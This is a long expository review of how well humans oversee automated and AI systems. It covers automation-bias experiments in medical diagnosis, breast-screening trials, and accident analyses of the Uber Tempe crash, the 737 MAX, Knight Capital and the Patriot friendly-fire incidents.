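Airline pilots train for emergencies far more than drivers do, but the benefit of that training may depend on knowing what is coming. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presented 18 airline pilots with three events that pilots regularly practise, including a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events came as they usually do in training, but less appropriately and with great variation when the same events came as a surprise. The cause of a surprise can also be unclear, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where pilots had to work out why the aircraft kept pushing its nose down.

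In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. As with drivers, being able to work the controls did not reliably show that a person understood the situation.

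When AI only gives advice, people don't have to take over from it, but they may still have too little time to judge the advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage, with or without an automated aid. When people saw the advice before inspecting the image, the shorter time made their decisions worse, as it did for people without the aid. When they inspected the image first and saw the advice afterwards, the shorter time did not measurably worsen their decisions.

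This suggests that letting people form their own view before they see the AI's would be an easy improvement for some jobs. But in both experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. An overseer with 4.5 seconds per image may therefore add more errors than they remove, whether they judge the image before or after seeing the AI's view.

The best form of advice may also depend on the time available. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who tended to accept wrong AI answers used the assistance differently from those who didn't. A hospital that tests an AI adviser on doctors who aren't rushed may therefore choose the wrong design for its emergency department.

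### What simulators and warned volunteers cannot show

Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and only five used real cars. Researchers can stage a crash in a simulator without hurting anyone, but drivers know they are safe and may not hurry. In one comparison that Favaro and colleagues cite, drivers took an average of 4.56 seconds to take over in a simulator and 3.08 seconds on a closed track. Simulator studies may therefore overestimate how long people need.

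Other features of the experiments make people look faster than they would be in ordinary use. Volunteers know that a takeover is likely, and many experience several in an hour. In the Delft experiment, the longest wait for a takeover request was a minute. A car owner might go weeks without one. Bainbridge's warning about uneventful displays therefore applies much more to the owner than to the volunteer.

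The averages can also leave out the worst results. If nine drivers respond in 3 seconds and the tenth never responds, the mean of the recorded times is still 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies have excluded such drivers, although they are most likely to crash. An experiment that starts timing at a warning also can't measure how people cope without a useful one, as in the 2018 Uber crash.

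Experiments are also too small to measure rare failures. At Delft, 57 drivers each completed nine takeovers, 513 in all, and none crashed. Even if each takeover counts as an independent test, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to about 1 in 170 takeovers. At that rate, a fleet of cars that made a million takeover requests a year would have almost 6,000 crashes a year. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is not suitable for estimating the likelihood of a crash or for recommending a safe time budget.

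## Experiments on whether people notice when AI is wrong

A doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from an AI system has no signal that it is time to act, unlike a driver in a takeover experiment, who hears a beep. The wrong diagnosis usually looks just like a right one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine. A radiologist with this bias may report a tumour that isn't there because the AI marked one, or miss a real tumour because the AI marked nothing.

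To measure automation bias, researchers show people AI recommendations for cases whose correct answers are already known. Some experiments use the AI's own mistakes, while others replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones, without telling participants which ones or how many. Accepting a wrong recommendation doesn't necessarily show automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. The most informative experiments therefore also measure how well people do without the AI.

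### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a good AI system starts to fail. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two graphs of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. Beforehand, they learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests.

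The sounds came in four blocks of ten, and half the sounds in each block were abnormal. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The others had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

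Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Accepting every recommendation in the first block would have given 90%, so human oversight lowered accuracy while the AI was working well. In the other three blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

The 58% is only a little above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, since there were two possible answers. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so a participant who rejected them all would have got a perfect score.

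Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who judged first also became less confident in their own initial judgements, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

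That doubt was fairly reasonable. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants the right answers, so their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly unaided, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, they disagree on 3 sounds in 10 on average. When it is right 60% of the time, they disagree on 4.5. The doctor might not notice that difference over ten sounds, and can't tell from a disagreement who is wrong. But in the last block they would disagree on 7.5 sounds in 10, which is much harder to miss.

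Participants who judged before seeing the recommendation got 52% right in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Judging first had been expected to help, because people who have already formed a view should be readier to defend it. But the gap may be due to chance, so it doesn't show that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points.

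The last block is also the hardest to interpret. The AI's reliability and the match between sound and graphs changed at the same time, so nobody can tell which affected the participants. The mismatch alone may have had little effect, since the unaided accuracy of those who judged first did not fall significantly. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, and none could examine a patient or check a blood pressure reading. An AI system that fell from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases would be an unusual failure, but a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

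### Experience and missing warnings

An earlier experiment found stronger effects among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

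| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The table doesn't show how the radiologists did without any suggestion, so part of the gap between right and wrong suggestions may come from the right ones helping them rather than the wrong ones misleading them.

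A smaller experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem, because nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in 23% with it. Very experienced readers' ratings didn't change. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on experts.

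A false alarm gives the person reading the scan something to check, but when the AI misses a tumour, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. An overseer who only double-checks the AI's warnings will therefore tend to miss the same things the AI misses.

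Wrong advice can mislead people whether they believe it comes from an AI or a human. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Experiments with planted errors show that AI can mislead people, but not whether people do better or worse overall with its help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the broadest answer. It combines 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

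Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The differences were 0.64 and 0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical result for people with AI would be better than about 74% of results for people alone, but only about 41% of results for the better of the two alone.

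The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
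| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust their own judgement. The people checking hotel reviews were hardly better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject, and their overrides added more errors than they removed.

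This is a problem for anyone who wants to add a human overseer to an AI system that already outperforms people. But when the AI won't be used alone, the relevant comparison is between people with its help and people without it. A hospital, for example, may be unwilling or legally unable to let an AI system diagnose patients by itself. In these experiments, people usually did better with AI help than without it.

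The experiments also predate most of today's AI. A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with the usual references, and some also had GPT-4. Sánchez gives median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. People also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice, and these doctors could presumably have scored much higher by following GPT-4 more often.

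A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues was more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, although again they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Explanations and confidence displays

In an interview about the mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making people feel accountable for their own decisions, among other remedies (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*). The first two are popular, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations lowered clinicians'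 accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

One possible reason is that some kinds of explanation help while others mislead. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients without AI or with one of three types of advice from GPT-4. They left the model's real mistakes in the advice.

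| Type of advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

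The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists the most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so a radiologist may stop thinking of other options. This is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's errors, but the table only weakly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Their advantage may have come largely from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy, but it had no significant advantage in cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The AI alone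 did better than every group of radiologists.

Citations are another form of explanation, and people can in principle check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an AI system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw the AI's answer and its sources, and judged whether the sources supported the answer. They could also change their own answers.

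The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%), which is far from blind acceptance.

Physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer, though, when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported the AI. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians judged for themselves whether a source was supportive. Those who were already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change their answer. Even so, a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so an overseer needs time to read the source carefully rather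 than just notice that it exists.

A confidence display did help in a randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

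Unlike the usual display, this one showed a rating from other models rather than from the AI that gave the advice, so it gave the physicians some independent information. However, the trial may overstate how well this works in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT had made the mistake itself, models trained on similar data might have made it too and shown a green light.

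### Making people judge first

Asking people to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to keep them thinking. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to work because earlier research, including a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments also gave it some support, since time pressure hurt performance less when people inspected the X-ray image before seeing the advice.

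The heart-sound experiment found no benefit. Some research even favours giving advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they saw them afterwards. The trial by Everett and colleagues found that both orders helped.

These results are compatible if judging first makes people slower to accept any advice, good or bad. The value of judging first would then depend on how often the advice is wrong and on whether people have good reasons for their first view. The participants who listened to heart sounds had only one short recording, and hearing it again after seeing the recommendation gave them no new evidence to settle a disagreement.

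People may also change their minds for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before they saw the AI's results. They sometimes changed a rating afterwards because the results showed something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

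Whether or not judging first improves the decision, it also produces a record of what people would have decided without the AI. An employer can use that record to see whether overseers are getting worse at the task or starting to disagree with the AI more often.

### Breast screening with AI

MASAI, the largest trial of people working with AI, had good results. The Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read those rated low or intermediate risk while two read those rated high risk. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

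Sánchez brings together the trial's results:

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Some of them are cancers that the screening missed, so a method that made radiologists careless could lead to more of them.

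*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final analysis of a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a set amount. AI support passed that test, and the gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's announcement of the results as fewer missed cancers, in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, therefore slightly overstates the finding for interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

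MASAI's results are consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the results of a whole screening programme, in which the AI was presumably right most of the time. The inexperienced group in the experiment rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. At those rates, radiologists' overall accuracy would be 61.7% if 30% of suggestions were wrong. If only 2% were wrong, it would be 78.5%, just over a percentage point below their accuracy with perfect advice. Automation bias therefore does little harm on average when the AI is rarely wrong, even if people catch very few of its errors.

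The same arithmetic applies to a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists became less accurate after using AI in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These results are very good for patients, but they are shares of all observations, including those where the AI was right. If an AI were wrong in one case out of 500, a person who copied its every answer would also do harm in at most 0.2% of cases. In the skin disease experiment, physicians abandoned a right answer in 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

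The share of all cases usually matters to a patient, while an engineer relying on the overseer to stop a rare and dangerous error needs the other figure. MASAI is good evidence for using AI in breast screening, but it doesn't show how radiologists would cope if the software suddenly failed.

### When people catch errors

The frequency of an AI's errors affects both how much harm they do and how easily people can learn to spot them. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. They had little choice, because with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, each radiologist would have had to read about 600 mammograms to see 12 errors. At that rate, more than half the participants in a typical experiment with 30 decisions would see no errors.

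Participants in these experiments therefore get much more practice with errors than most overseers do. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long use of a very accurate system may increase people's trust in it, and Bainbridge's argument about uneventful displays suggests that their attention would drift. The experiments probably exaggerate the total harm from automation bias, but they may underestimate how hard it is to notice the first error after a year without any.

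Feedback on the right answer could help people learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. In experiments that gave people explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (effect size 0.30).

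The evidence that feedback causes this reversal is tentative. The positive figure rests on only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. In three studies with more detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

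They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who think researchers have been too quick to blame human bias. In some experiments, even a perfectly rational person couldn't have worked out the right answer from the information available, so a participant who followed a wrong recommendation wasn't necessarily careless. Organisations may likewise ask overseers to catch errors that nobody could detect from the information on their screens.

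Some overseers can get feedback much sooner than others. A plant operator may find out within minutes whether the AI was right about a temperature. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn about a missed cancer until the next screening, if at all. An employer can partly make up for slow or missing feedback by mixing in old cases with known answers and telling overseers afterwards how they did.

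A 2025 trial in Pakistan shows that training alone isn't enough to ensure that people notice when AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

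The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points averaged over all six cases, only three of which had errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

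People also find it hard to tell from their own impressions whether an AI has influenced them for the better. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy didn't change did, so feeling influenced didn't indicate whether the influence was good. A course in which students work through cases with planted errors and then see the right answers would give them better evidence of the AI's effect than their own impressions do.

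Independent information also helps people catch errors, and an organisation can preserve it by having people make their own assessment before they see the AI's. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. The researchers found this combination better than conventional reading. Because the radiologists don't know while reading whether the AI has marked anything, the lack of a mark doesn't influence them. This method takes more of their time than MASAI's, which saved nearly half the reading.

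A second source is of little use if checking it takes too long. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis that an AI has argued for in several fluent paragraphs can take as long as making one from scratch.

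## Accidents and near misses in which people had to overrule a machine

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators study people who had to overrule a machine when lives or a great deal of money depended on it. Four well-known failures are the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003, Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In a fifth case, from 1983, a Soviet officer rightly distrusted a warning of nuclear attack.

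Only the Uber car used machine learning. The other four systems were ordinary automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. They are still relevant to AI because the people in charge of them also had to notice a problem, understand it and intervene in time.

### A test car that left emergency braking to its operator

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 miles per hour in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

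| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system identifies an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from a phone |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
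| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. These were all rules that engineers had chosen rather than behaviour the system had learned from data.

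The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. That was probably enough for someone watching the road with a foot above the brake, as Uber required, since test drivers in the Californian road trials took over in 1.14 seconds on average. Someone waiting for an alert would have had too little time, because even an alert that sounded as soon as the system identified the emergency would have left 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in experiments.

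An attentive operator might also have lost time waiting to see whether the car would brake. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and nothing in the car showed that the system had misjudged the pedestrian.

Investigators who visited the site at night found that the streetlights gave enough light to see her, although the dashcam footage makes the road look too dark for that.

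Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators at work. The operator spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down, and regular checks could have revealed this kind of lapse.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Elish's moral crumple zone only partly fits this case, because the operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. However, Uber had given one person the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about, with few safeguards if that person's attention failed.

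After the crash, Uber phased out the braking delay and let the system brake to soften an unavoidable impact. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, brought back the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time.

### Minutes of warnings in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX pilots had more time than the operator in Tempe, but a much harder problem to understand. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two other switches.

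NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* compares the pilot responses Boeing assumed with those of three crews on real flights. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice an unwanted stabilizer movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots didn't get the other warnings such a fault would cause. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

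The first of the three crews flew for Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was adjusting the stabilizer by itself. The captain cut the stabilizer's power and then restored it, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018. They corrected the first two nose-down movements of the stabilizer. The movements then stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were extended, because MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. They kept correcting it but did not recognise a runaway stabilizer, and they did not fully counter the last few movements.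 All 189 people on board died.

Before the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a description of the fault to the flight manual, with instructions to cut power to the stabilizer motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines captain began to correct the stabilizer about 12 seconds after it first moved. The flight data suggest that the crew then cut the power. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they apparently restored the power. MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

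People often cite three, four or ten seconds as the time pilots had. The first two are assumed response times. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance of three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, while a summary by the House Transportation Committee (2020) gives four. Whichever is right, an international review of the aircraft's certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

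The ten-second figure comes from a 2012 simulator test described in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. A typical response took about 4 seconds, but one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, yet the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

The ten-second figure comes from a test during a steep, tightening turn, so it does not show how long the pilots who crashed had to save their aircraft. The second Lion Air crew kept flying for more than eight minutes after the stabilizer first moved automatically. They had time to cut power to the stabilizer, but did not understand which of many warnings mattered most.

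Soon after the Lion Air crash, the retired NTSB investigator Roger Cox wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not (Fortune, 2018). Both crews had the same fault, and Boeing had told very few pilots that MCAS existed. The first crew did not need to know about it, because they could see what the stabilizer was doing and knew how to stop it. This supports the view that an overseer can manage a machine without knowing how it works. The Ethiopian crash shows that the right procedure alone may not be enough, because cutting the power stopped the stabilizer from moving further but did not reverse the movement MCAS had already caused.

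The FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service (*Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, Claims Journal, 2020). Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but not which reading is wrong. The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause when they assess how pilots will respond. Boeing's simulator tests had the same weakness as the tests that timed crews at the Salem nuclear plant, where the simulator could not reproduce the worst fault.

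### Knight Capital's missing instruction to disconnect

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, used an automatic router to split customers' orders and send them to stock exchanges. After investigating the router's failure, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reported in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that Knight had installed new software in late July 2012, but a technician had missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, without testing whether the code still worked.

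On 1 August, the events went as follows:

1. At about 8:01 in the morning, Knight's computers began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned the old code. They sent 97 before the market opened.
2. At 9:30 the market opened. The eighth server started to process customers' orders with the old code and kept trading after the orders were complete.
3. Senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from.
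4. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made matters worse, because the old code then ran on those servers too.
5. After about 45 minutes, the orders stopped.

The router had made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 every second, from 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. Nobody could have reviewed each trade, but that was not necessary to stop them all.

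Knight's staff needed to understand the fault to repair the software, but not to disconnect it from the market. An automatic trading halt would not have required a diagnosis either. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

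The account also had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

The e-mails could have given Knight almost an hour and a half to find the problem before trading began. However, Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages as they arrived.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after staff left test data in a trading system. It fixed that system but did not consider how to stop its other systems from sending erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, according to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

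### False warnings of missile attack

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, identify and fire at targets largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

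The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not include a timeline of the shootdowns or how many seconds the operators had. According to the summary, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

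Trusting the software made more sense for a heavy missile attack than for this war. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they defended, and none did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside nine real ones. An operator who knew this would have good reason to look for other evidence before firing.

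A system can identify nearly everything it detects correctly and still be wrong in many of the cases where it fires. The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 missions, but these were 2 of its 11 engagements, a friendly-fire rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory described as unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, along with better identification and more shared information. But exercising more control takes time, which a crew might not have in a heavy missile attack.

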